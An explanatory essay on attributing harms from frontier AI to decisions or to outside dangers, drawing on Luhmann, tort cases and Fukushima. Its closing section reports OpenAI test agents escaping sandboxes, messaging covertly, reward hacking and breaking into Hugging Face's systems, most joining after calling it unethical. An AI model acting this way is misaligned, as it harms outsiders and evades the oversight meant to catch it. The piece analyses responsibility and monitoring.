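# Decided Risk and External Danger: How Harms from Frontier AI Are Attributed

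## What separates a decided risk from an external danger?

In the sociology of risk, a decided risk is a possible harm that an observer attributes to a decision by a particular person or organization, including a decision not to act. An external danger is one that the observer attributes to something outside that person's or organization's decisions. The distinction comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), who called the two "risk" and "danger". It is part of the wider subject of attribution, the act of naming the cause of a harm, whether by a court, a company, a regulator or the public.

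Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made attribution a practical matter for AI. When such a model contributes to a harm, the company that built it, the customers who used it and the people harmed often name different causes. Their answers affect who pays and what the company has to change before its next release.

### Luhmann's definition

Luhmann paired risk with danger and defined both by how an observer explains a loss. Most writing on risk treats safety as its opposite, but Luhmann thought that pairing was of little use because every option open to a decision-maker carries some possible loss. For example, someone who drives slowly to avoid an accident may arrive late, or an impatient driver may hit the car from behind.

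An observer asks whether a possible harm would happen without some decision. The harm is a risk for the person or organisation under discussion if it depends on their decision, and a danger if the observer traces it to their surroundings, such as the weather, a disease or a stranger's conduct. Luhmann's *Risk* ties the concept of risk to the harmful and unexpected consequences of a decision "attributable to a decision maker".

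The standard illustration is the umbrella. Before umbrellas existed, getting wet in the rain was a danger. Once a person can carry one, getting wet follows from the decision to leave it at home, and carrying it brings the new risk of losing it. The rain hasn't changed, but the invention has added an option, so an observer can attribute the soaking to a decision. Knowledge can have the same effect as an invention. Smoking always damaged health, but Egner and Pott, in *Risiko und Raum*, point out that medical findings, and the campaigns that spread them, turned the damage into something that depends on a decision.

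The word "risk" has a history in disputes of this kind. *Risikokompetenz* (Bonß, Raupp and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the long-distance trade, mainly by sea, of the Italian city-states in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant who believed that God had sent a storm still had to answer for choosing to put to sea. Contracts set out who would bear a loss. *Pojem rizika*, the Slovenian version of Luhmann's chapter on the concept of risk, quotes one formula that combines risk, peril and the fortune of God. Luhmann also noticed that older talk of the goddess Fortuna had allowed people in power to avoid responsibility for their failures by attributing them to her.

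On Luhmann's account, whether a harm is called a risk or a danger depends on the observer. The outside world contains no risks, he argues, because it contains no distinctions, expectations, evaluations or probabilities. People bring these with them when they look at a hazard. After a stock market crash, traders can blame their own trading or political events, and both may be real causes. Traders who blame their own trading treat the crash as a risk, while those who blame political events treat it as a danger.

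One party's risk can therefore be another party's danger. Lau (1992) writes in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks* that the owner of a nuclear power station risks losing an investment if the reactor fails, but that this risk is out of all proportion to the danger for people who live nearby. Luhmann concluded from such cases that residents who had no part in the decision will not accept the hazard just because an expert shows them that its probability is small, much as smokers who accept the harm from their own cigarettes may object to much smaller harms from someone else's factory. He adds that people accept a calculation of risk only below the threshold at which they would experience the loss as a catastrophe, and that those who decide probably set this threshold differently from those who have to live with the decision.

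An omission can also count as a decision. *Risk and Security* (Kaufmann and Wichum, 2016), an essay on German theories of risk, summarises Luhmann's view that even deciding not to decide may be a risk. Luhmann applied this only if it is clear enough what the person should have done. Otherwise, every harm would be the fault of everyone who failed to prevent it.

Suppose a company releases a new AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software, after weighing the revenue against the chance that criminals will misuse it. A criminal group uses the model to find a hole in the record system of a hospital that has never used the product, and locks the hospital's files. The attack was a risk of the release for the company, but for the hospital the release was a danger, as far outside its control as a flood. This debate calls the company the decision-maker, because its choice creates the possible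 harm, and the hospital the affected party, because it may suffer the harm without having had a say.

Suppose criminals attack a hospital's record system, and the hospital had put off installing a repair that the supplier issued a month earlier. An observer can then attribute part of the loss to the hospital's decision to wait, though most people would first name the criminals' decision to attack.

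### Giddens and Beck

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens drew a similar distinction in the 1999 Reith Lectures for the BBC. He contrasted "external" risk, which comes from nature or the fixed conditions of traditional life, with "manufactured" risk, which human knowledge creates through its effects on the world. Bad harvests, floods and plagues are external, while climate change is manufactured, and people have little past experience to guide them in handling it. Giddens sorts hazards by their origin, so the attack on the hospital is a manufactured risk for both the company and the hospital. Everything a frontier model does counts as manufactured, so his distinction does not help settle a dispute between a developer and an injured stranger. Luhmann's is more useful there because it classifies a harm separately for each party, according to whose decision was involved.

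Ulrich Beck, the German sociologist who popularised the phrase "risk society" in the 1980s, used the term "organised irresponsibility" to describe how some harms escape attribution altogether. As Kaufmann and Wichum explain it, the law assigns guilt by finding who caused the damage, and this fails when the damage comes from a long chain of specialised work in which everyone has a small part. Their example is climate change, where everyone is an accomplice but no one is the culprit, and the outcome starts to look like a natural fate. AI products have a similar chain behind them. One firm may supply data, another train the model, a third build an application on it and a fourth deploy that application, and each can truthfully point to the others' part in a harm. Luhmann conceded that some losses build up from so many decisions that no observer can trace them to any one.

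### Is every attribution arbitrary?

If the label depends on the observer, it seems that a company can call any harm external and nobody can say the company is wrong. Some of Luhmann's followers are open to this objection. Karafillidis (2010), in *Risiken, ihre Organisation und die Technik ihrer Vermeidung*, asks whether the decision to build Stuttgart 21, a large and bitterly disputed railway project in southern Germany, was risky. He answers that it was, because numerous observers now see it that way, and only this can settle the question. On that view, a bad outcome can turn a decision into a risky one years later. Even Lau, who takes scientific evidence seriously, says that where to begin or stop a causal explanation is often a pragmatic matter. Beck rejected such relativism and insisted that the large hazards of modern technology were facts.

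In a note to his chapter, Luhmann denies that his position is idealist or subjectivist. For a scientific observer, he holds, the word "risk" refers to entirely objective matters, but nothing guarantees that most observers will identify them in the same way.

This allows a firmer reply than Luhmann's. Anyone who attributes a harm to a decision is committed to the factual claims that somebody made the choice or had the chance to make it, that they had another option, and that taking it would probably have prevented the harm. Blame also requires that the person knew what might follow or could have found out. Letters, test results and meeting minutes can show any of these claims to be false, and an attribution that depends on a false claim is mistaken, whoever makes it.

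The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how evidence can change the way a harm is attributed. For about a week nobody knew why the shuttle had exploded, and according to Bonß and colleagues there was talk of ending the programme, because nobody could yet be held responsible for the hazard. The presidential commission later found that a seal in one of the booster rockets had failed. Engineers at the contractor had advised in writing against launching in such cold weather, and the officials who made the final decision had not known of that advice. Anyone who still attributed the disaster to the mysteries of space flight would be mistaken. Observers could still argue about how to divide the blame between the contractor's managers and the space agency, but this was a much narrower dispute.

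Evidence can also show that people caused a harm without being to blame for it. Luhmann's example, in Kaufmann and Wichum's account, is the thinning of the ozone layer, which is now seen as a consequence of the decision to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody imagined this result when the chemicals were introduced, so the people who first decided to use them contributed to the harm but were not reckless. Courts have their own doctrines for distinguishing cause from blame. The judgment can also change as research advances. Lau credits science with turning global dangers "from fate to option", and anyone who carries on after that point is making a choice.

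The reply answers only part of the objection. Evidence can show that a manager could have delayed a launch, but attributing the omission to the manager also depends on whether the manager had a duty to delay. Beck's long chains of small contributions also remain hard to attribute. Still, the charge of arbitrariness goes too far, because a company whose own files record a choice cannot truthfully claim that nobody made one.

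### How a developer makes a frontier model

Building a frontier model involves a long series of choices, many of which leave a written record. The developer first collects an enormous amount of text and code, and usually images, from the public internet, licensed collections and, increasingly, the output of other models. Staff then filter this material, deciding which sources to keep, how much weight to give each, and whether to remove material that might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Leaving such material in is an omission, but by Luhmann's condition it counts as a decision if the staff knew of the hazard and had a workable filter.

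Pre-training comes next. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. A program repeatedly has it predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This runs for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The developer chooses the size of the model, the amount of data and computing power, and when to stop. Nobody programs the resulting abilities individually, which is why people often say that an ability "emerged".

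A pre-trained model can continue text but does not yet work well as an assistant. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. This training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage the developer makes fairly specific choices about which tasks to set and what to reward. A developer that rewards a model for finishing long programming jobs is preparing it to work as an agent, an AI model set up to use tools and carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If the score measures only whether the job is finished, the training may also reward shortcuts that the developer would never have approved.

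Before releasing a model, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. Testers often switch off the usual safeguards to find the upper limit of an ability. These safeguards block or detect harmful behaviour, and include filters on requests and answers, monitoring of use, and isolation from the internet. The developer decides which abilities to look for, how hard to look, how well to seal off the test environment, and what result would be bad enough to delay the product. A hazard that nobody tested for may come as a surprise, but someone still decided not to test for it.

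Releasing a model involves several decisions. The developer can offer the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, or it can publish the model's weights for anyone to download, after which the model is practically impossible to recall. The developer also sets the safeguards and decides who may use the model and with which tools. When reports of trouble arrive, it has to decide whether to change any of this. In the hospital's case, an investigator would probably look first at what the tests had shown about break-ins and who had read the results before the release.

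### Four places to put the cause

Observers can attribute a harm from AI to four broad causes: the developer, another person or firm, the AI system itself, or circumstances. Small changes to the hospital story shift the cause from one to another, and each attribution can be tested against a different kind of evidence.

| Place | In the hospital's case | Evidence that would weaken the attribution |
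|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company released the model although its tests had shown skill at break-ins | The attackers had the same help from older tools and would have succeeded anyway |
| Another person or firm | The criminals chose to attack, and the hospital put off a repair | The company knew of this kind of misuse and could have blocked it at little cost |
| The AI system itself | No criminals were involved: an agent working on another task entered the hospital's network without an instruction to do so | The company's training rewarded such behaviour, or earlier tests had shown it |
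| Circumstances | A flaw unknown to anyone, or a faulty network connection, left the way open | Somebody had set up the connection, or had received a warning about it |

For the developer, only the top row describes a decided risk. The other three rows place the cause outside its decisions, so a company that wants to present the harm as an external danger can point to any of them. For the hospital, every row except its own delay over the repair is an external danger, and it may not much care which explanation the company prefers.

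The AI system differs from the other entries in the list because Luhmann attributed decisions to persons and to social systems such as organisations, and an AI model is neither. An observer who attributes the harm to the model alone must accept either a new kind of decision-maker or a harm for which nobody is responsible. Harm blamed on circumstances can often be traced to someone, since a faulty connection usually has an owner. An observer can also attribute the harm to several sources at once. The criminals may have carried out the attack, the hospital may have neglected a repair, and the company may have released a model that it knew was good at break-ins.

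## How does the law tell someone's doing from misfortune?

Courts separate human action from misfortune whenever an injured person asks for compensation. They do not use Luhmann's terms, and no single legal rule matches his distinction between decided risk and external danger. A defendant who wants to argue that a harm did not result from its own decisions has to rely on one of several doctrines, each with its own test. English, Scottish and American judges developed many of these tests in disputes about escaping water.

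### The parts of a negligence claim

The usual legal claim after an accident is negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that it breached this duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the defendant's liability. A defendant can point to an outside cause at each of these stages, but the argument differs at each one.

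According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and frontier AI developers already have this duty. If criminals used a model to lock a hospital's files, the hospital could therefore sue the developer even if it had never been a customer. To contest the duty, a defendant has to argue that it did not create the hazard. Many American judges follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) quotes the Restatement's rule that a person whose conduct has created no risk of physical harm owes no duty of care, apart from a list of exceptions. For example, someone who merely sees a flood heading for a stranger's house usually has no legal duty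 to act.

To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, courts consider foreseeability, or whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated this kind of harm. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856), a water main leaked into a house during the severe frost of 1855, after the company's apparatus had worked for about 25 years. The Court of Exchequer found for the company because a reasonable waterworks would prepare for the frosts it knew from experience, but not for one this severe.

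To establish factual cause, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A defendant can reply that something else would have caused the harm anyway. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a House of Lords case, water from a leaking pipe at a council tower block had washed away the embankment under a gas main. The gas company also blamed the council for blocked drains nearby, but the trial judge found that clear drains would have made no difference.

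Scope of liability keeps a careless person from paying for everything that follows from one mistake. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter in an open law casebook, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a trauma surgeon's parked car. The surgeon reaches the hospital late, and a patient dies in the care of a less experienced doctor. The collision may be a factual cause of the death, but the Restatement limits liability to harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", or legally wrongful. Careless reversing is wrongful because it risks damaging cars and injuring people nearby, so the patient's death looks like bad luck.

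In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a real case. A doctor had negligently led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and, unrelatedly, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, so the mistake was a factual cause of the costs of both conditions. The court made the doctor pay only for the haemophilia, because the advice had concerned that risk alone and autism could arise in any pregnancy.

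Foreseeability matters again here. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, which later caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the fire. They could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that they could not have known it would burn on water. A developer whose own tests had shown that a model was skilled at break-ins would struggle to use a similar defence. It would have a better defence on factual cause if it could show that the criminals would have succeeded with older tools.

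### Nature, strangers and dangerous things

An act of God is a defence for harm from extraordinary natural events. It matters mainly where a defendant can be liable without having been careless, since in a negligence claim an unforeseeable storm already counts against a breach. In *Transco*, Lord Hobhouse defined it as an accident that is due to natural causes, "directly and exclusively, without human intervention", and that no reasonable foresight and care could have prevented. Being careful is therefore not enough. If a well-maintained machine fails for no reason that anyone can find, the owner was not negligent but cannot use the defence, because nature did not cause the failure. Judges have disagreed over minor natural events. One in 1871 thought that a rat gnawing through a wooden gutter was an act of God, while Lord Hobhouse cited a 1750 decision to the contrary.

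An intervening act is a later act by someone else, or a later natural event, that may break the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In a well-known Australian case, somebody blocked a washbasin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running, and the water ruined goods in a shop on a floor below. In 1913 the Privy Council held that the owner, who had maintained a reasonable water supply, was not responsible for a stranger's malicious act.

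American courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable despite a stranger's later act. The second Restatement called an act that ends the defendant's liability a "superseding cause", but a crime did not count as one if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), in a case about a person hurt while going to help a taxi driver, recounts a lower court's version of this rule, under which even a criminal act does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks the defendant should have anticipated.

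The third Restatement drops the term and applies its ordinary limit on the scope of liability to human acts and natural events alike. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. In one version a sinkhole swallows the car, and in the other a train driver with plenty of time to stop runs it over out of malice. Under the Restatement, the manufacturer escapes liability in both versions because neither event was among the foreseeable risks that made the defect dangerous, and it doesn't matter that the second was a murder.

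Goldberg and Zipursky object that this misstates the law. Courts have long held that a person generally has no duty to prevent someone else from harming a third party, and dismiss many claims on that ground before considering foreseeability. In 1999, for example, a federal appeals court threw out a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by the owner of buildings that terrorists had bombed. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, however, says that the two Restatements reach much the same conclusions. Both views may be right about different cases. The wording hardly matters if the defendant plainly owed a duty and the crime was the very thing to guard against, but it matters a good deal in cases like the fertiliser claim, because under the newer approach a jury would usually decide foreseeability.

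Product liability focuses on the product rather than the seller's conduct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes it as strict liability for commercial sellers, which means that a seller may have to pay even if it was not careless. The claimant must instead prove that the product was defective. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the third Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design, such as a kettle that leaves the factory with a loose wire. If every kettle has the same fault, the claimant has to show that the design itself is defective. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentator's newsletter, notes that since 1998 the Restatement has judged designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict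 liability. In practice, the claimant usually has to show that a safer design was available. A seller can still attribute the harm to an outside cause, typically by showing that the buyer altered the product or used it in a way nobody would expect. The definition of a manufacturing defect is hard to apply to a frontier model, because no design specifies what a particular answer should be.

Some activities carry strict liability because they are inherently hazardous. The third Restatement, as reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) sets out the second Restatement's longer list of factors, which included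 whether the activity suited the place. Simmons (2009) adds that the newer version also removed the activity's value to the community as a reason for leniency. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) records the older rule that strict liability applies even if a force of nature causes the harm. English judges took a different view, for reasons that go back to a case about a flooded coal mine.

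### Three floods

In the early 1860s John Rylands and a partner had a reservoir built for their mill in Lancashire. The engineer and contractor found old mine shafts under the site, loosely filled with soil, and did not take proper care over them. The mill owners knew nothing of this. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts, ran along abandoned workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made the mill owners pay for the damage.

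The judges approved the rule that a person who brings onto land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth explained it by contrasting two earlier mining cases. In the first, water had drained by gravity from one mine into a lower one, and the owner of the upper mine was not liable. In the second, the upper owner had pumped up extra water, which ran down into the neighbour's mine, and he was liable even though the pumping was not negligent. Lord Cranworth attributed the damage in the first case to "the act of God" and in the second to "the act of the Defendant". This is close to the sociologists' distinction, except that bringing in the water was enough to make the defendant liable, whether or not he had known of the hazard or chosen badly.

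The judges had reason to be strict about reservoirs. Lord Hoffmann recalls in *Transco* that a dam near Sheffield burst in 1864 and killed about 250 people. But the rule left open whether an act of God might excuse the owner, and that question came up within a few years.

The defendant in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876) owned a chain of artificial ornamental lakes that had caused no trouble for many years. On 18 June 1872, after extraordinary rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off several county bridges. The jury found that she had not been negligent and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood, although she might have prevented the damage if she had anticipated it. On these findings, the Court of Appeal treated the flood as an act of God and excused her.

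The county's lawyers argued that the weight of the water already in the lakes must have helped the rain break the dams. Lord Justice Mellish, who had argued the losing side in *Rylands* as a barrister, replied that the floodwater was in law the only proximate cause: "It is the last drop which makes the cup overflow." This is unconvincing as physics, because the last drop makes a cup overflow only if the cup is already full. But it meant that the law disregarded a decision to store water once the weather was extreme enough.

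The third case comes from Greenock, a port town on the Clyde. In 1908 the town corporation buried a stream in a culvert and levelled its little valley to make a children's playground. It also built a paddling pool at the culvert's mouth, and admitted that the works held back about half of the water that would otherwise have gone down. There was a flood in 1909. In August 1912 more than an hour of exceptionally heavy rain sent water down the nearby road, where it swept away a garage and brought down railway walls. Two railway companies sued, and the House of Lords held the town liable in *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917) and its companion case, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation* (1917).

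The rain was extraordinary in both 1872 and 1912, but the judges applied different tests. Mellish compared the flood with what the owner could have expected. In the Greenock appeals, the Lord Chancellor compared the town's works with the channel they had replaced. He said that anyone who interferes with a stream must make sure that the substitute can carry the water "brought down even by extraordinary rainfall". The Lords also expected more foresight, since violent floods are bound to come from time to time even if nobody can say when. If the judges of 1876 had applied the later test, the owner of the lakes would probably have had to show that the flood would have destroyed the bridges even without the lakes.

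The Greenock decisions did not overrule *Nichols v Marsland*. They came from Scotland, where the rule in *Rylands* does not apply, though the Lords assumed that the two countries treated acts of God alike. The facts may also explain part of the difference. Mellish had said in *Nichols* that a flood no greater than earlier ones might not have excused the defendant, and Greenock had flooded three years before. In *Transco* Lord Hobhouse still defended the 1876 decision in *Nichols*. Lord Hoffmann was less convinced, and pointed out that heavy rain does not usually make the damage any less a consequence of storing the water.

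Lord Hoffmann added that the excuses had left the rule "not particularly strict", and that the lawyers before the House knew of no reported claim that had succeeded under it since 1945. The gas company also lost, because the House considered the council's pipe an ordinary use of land. Parliament had set a tougher rule for water companies in a 1991 act, which makes them liable for an escape from their pipes "however caused", with no exception for natural events or vandals.

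### Fukushima

The same argument arose on a far larger scale in Japan. On 11 March 2011 the strongest earthquake in the country's recorded history sent a tsunami of up to 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water cut off power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's 1961 nuclear compensation law makes the operator of a plant liable whether or not anyone was careless, except when the damage comes from "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". The government decided that this exception did not apply to the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, though few events seem to fit the description better. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore had to compensate the people who had fled their homes. The exception is thus much narrower than the one that protected the owner of the lakes from liability.

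Meanwhile, there was a wider argument about what kind of event the accident had been. In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi calls this an "attribution conflict", an idea drawn from Luhmann's theory. People in such a conflict disagree about what caused a loss and who is responsible for it, as well as how likely or serious it was. Immediately after the accident, political and business leaders described it as a natural disaster beyond every scenario they had assumed. Many citizens, journalists and sociologists called this an evasion of responsibility.

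The independent commission that Japan's parliament set up sided firmly with the critics. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" because TEPCO and its regulators had known about the tsunami hazard for years and had put off dealing with it. Iguchi is uneasy about this conclusion. The book argues that the commission turned an event nobody could fully control into an ordinary, preventable accident, and that blaming institutions gave the impression that nuclear technology itself was not at fault. This is a fair point about what blame can hide, but it does not show that the commission was wrong about TEPCO, since a company can ignore a warning and also run a technology whose hazards nobody fully understands.

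Much of the litigation concerned one warning. In 2002 a government body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the coast. In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO, based on that assessment, gave a possible tsunami height of more than 15 metres at the plant. The company asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further and did not start building defences. Several courts then had to decide the legal consequences.

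| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Evacuees against the state, Supreme Court | State not liable: a sea wall designed for the predicted wave would probably not have stopped the real one |
| July 2022 | Shareholders against former executives, Tokyo District Court | Four executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Criminal trial of former executives, Supreme Court | Acquittal of the two surviving defendants upheld |
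| June 2025 | Shareholders against former executives, Tokyo High Court | Payment order overturned |

The shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, so any money would have gone to TEPCO, not the evacuees. The Taipei Times (2025) put the award at US$92 billion and reported that it was thought to be Japan's largest in a civil suit. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, covers the criminal ruling of 5 March 2025 and the High Court's reversal of the award on 6 June.

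The District Court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and held that the executives had been obliged to act on it. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges thought protective measures would have taken about two years, and that the executives' failure to act for longer than that was a major cause of the accident. They also noted that workers had already made some rooms watertight elsewhere at the plant and at other companies' plants. The objection that a sea wall would have failed doesn't apply to watertight doors, which would have kept the water away from the power supply after it came ashore.

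JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the High Court looked at the same assessment and found that the tsunami was not foreseeable. It did so even though someone had calculated a wave of about the right height three years earlier. According to Nuclear Engineering International, presiding judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for rushing into construction work against a huge tsunami. The two courts disagreed less about what the executives had known than about how reliable a warning must be before ignoring it is a breach of duty.

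In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. The answer ought to depend partly on the cost of the precaution. A warning too weak to justify an enormous sea wall may still justify watertight doors. The District Court's reasoning seems stronger on this point because the court identified a fairly cheap measure that the industry already knew how to carry out.

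### What a court has to settle

Iguchi can describe both sides of an attribution conflict without resolving it, but a judge has to decide the case. When the evidence remains unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In a negligence claim that is the claimant, so a loss whose cause nobody can establish stays with the person who suffered it, much as a loss from bad weather would. A defendant who pleads an act of God has to prove it, so any remaining doubt about that defence counts against the defendant.

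Courts can also divide responsibility for a harm that the public tends to blame on one party. Goldberg and Zipursky describe an older view that each injury had a single final cause, and that anyone earlier in the chain was not liable. They imagine a train driver who fails to sound the horn and a careless motorist who pushes another person's car onto the track. Under the old view, only the motorist would pay. A modern American jury can instead assign, say, 30 per cent of the fault to the train driver and 70 per cent to the motorist, and divide the damages in those proportions. If the victim was careless too, the jury can assign the victim a share of the fault. A natural event gets no share, because nobody can collect damages from it. Courts deal with natural events through the tests for cause and scope. A defendant may therefore prefer to blame a storm, which could excuse it altogether, rather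 than a partner with whom it would have to share the damages.

Legal liability does not always require blame for a particular choice. Lord Cranworth held the mill owners responsible for escaping water "however careful" they might have been, and the Japanese statute treats nuclear plant operators the same way. TEPCO had to compensate the evacuees without any court first deciding whether a manager should have ordered watertight doors. When the High Court reached that question in June 2025, it ruled that the four former executives owed the company nothing.

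## How did OpenAI and Anthropic explain break-ins by their own models?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had targeted outsiders' computer systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are American developers of frontier models, and AISI is a government body that tests such models. All three had been running evaluations of hacking ability, which typically ask a model to retrieve hidden information from a practice target. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, as they often do, but nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company.

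The tests were an external danger to the outsiders. It is less clear whether the developers could also call the attacks an external danger, but they published enough detail for readers to compare the causes they named with the decisions they recorded.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

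OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the break-in on 21 July. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public products, and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, attributing the attack to the models. It also wrote that its safeguards for released models were "intentionally not enabled", which points to a decision by the company.

Some headlines gave only the first explanation. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites a broadcaster's report that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also called the event an autonomous attack, but he still treated OpenAI as responsible for putting it right. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences,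 and for the details of the hack.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), presents the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That is accurate as far as anyone has shown. But a harm can be a decided risk even if nobody directed it, as in *Rylands v Fletcher*, where the mill owners never directed their water into the neighbouring mine. OpenAI's sentence also includes the condition "without proper safeguards", and the company had decided which safeguards to use.

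### The decisions OpenAI recorded

OpenAI meant most of its test agents to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). From May onwards, some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report calls the result an emergent "message board". "Emergent" is fair in that no engineer designed the board, but some staff knew about it well before the attack.

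| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After agents had caused an outage, staff took the affected service offline and tightened access to it |
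| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity, which they then connected to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response in early July did not know about the board or grasp its importance. This resembles the Challenger launch, where the engineers' advice never reached the officials who made the final decision. Not knowing may excuse particular managers, but it excuses the company much less, because the company had decided how warnings would be passed on. Letting the run continue on 27 June also counts as a decision under Luhmann's condition for omissions, because staff had considered whether to stop it. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

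The delay may also have given the research model behind most of the attack an opportunity to practise the behaviour, because the model was in training during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Stopping in May might have removed both that opportunity and a means of carrying out the behaviour.

OpenAI also measured how much the missing safeguards mattered. In a new test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests where the break-in happened. It estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is based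 on the monitoring system in use in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the version available in early July might have done less well.

Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking also prevents them from measuring how well a model can hack. This reason does not apply to monitoring, since a monitor that alerts a person to a breach does not reduce the model's ability on its assigned task. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

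The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Including unsolved tasks was defensible, because a test without them would soon stop measuring progress. Leaving agents without an acceptable way to report that a task could not be done was harder to defend. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases by rewarding them when they do.

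Finally, OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found increasing rates of elaborate "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The training then reinforced this cheating. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the messaging started when this habit generalised to agents that were supposed to work alone. A direct test would be to train a similar model without the team exercises and see whether the messaging disappeared.

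### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's premises, for which they took no payment.

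They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had accidentally received an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be beaten by the intended method. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

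The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to attribute the attack to a simple misunderstanding. The test instructions limited them to one intended method. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in because it might help the group. Others refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical". But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the main phase of the attack soon joined it, so refusals were too rare to count as a safeguard.

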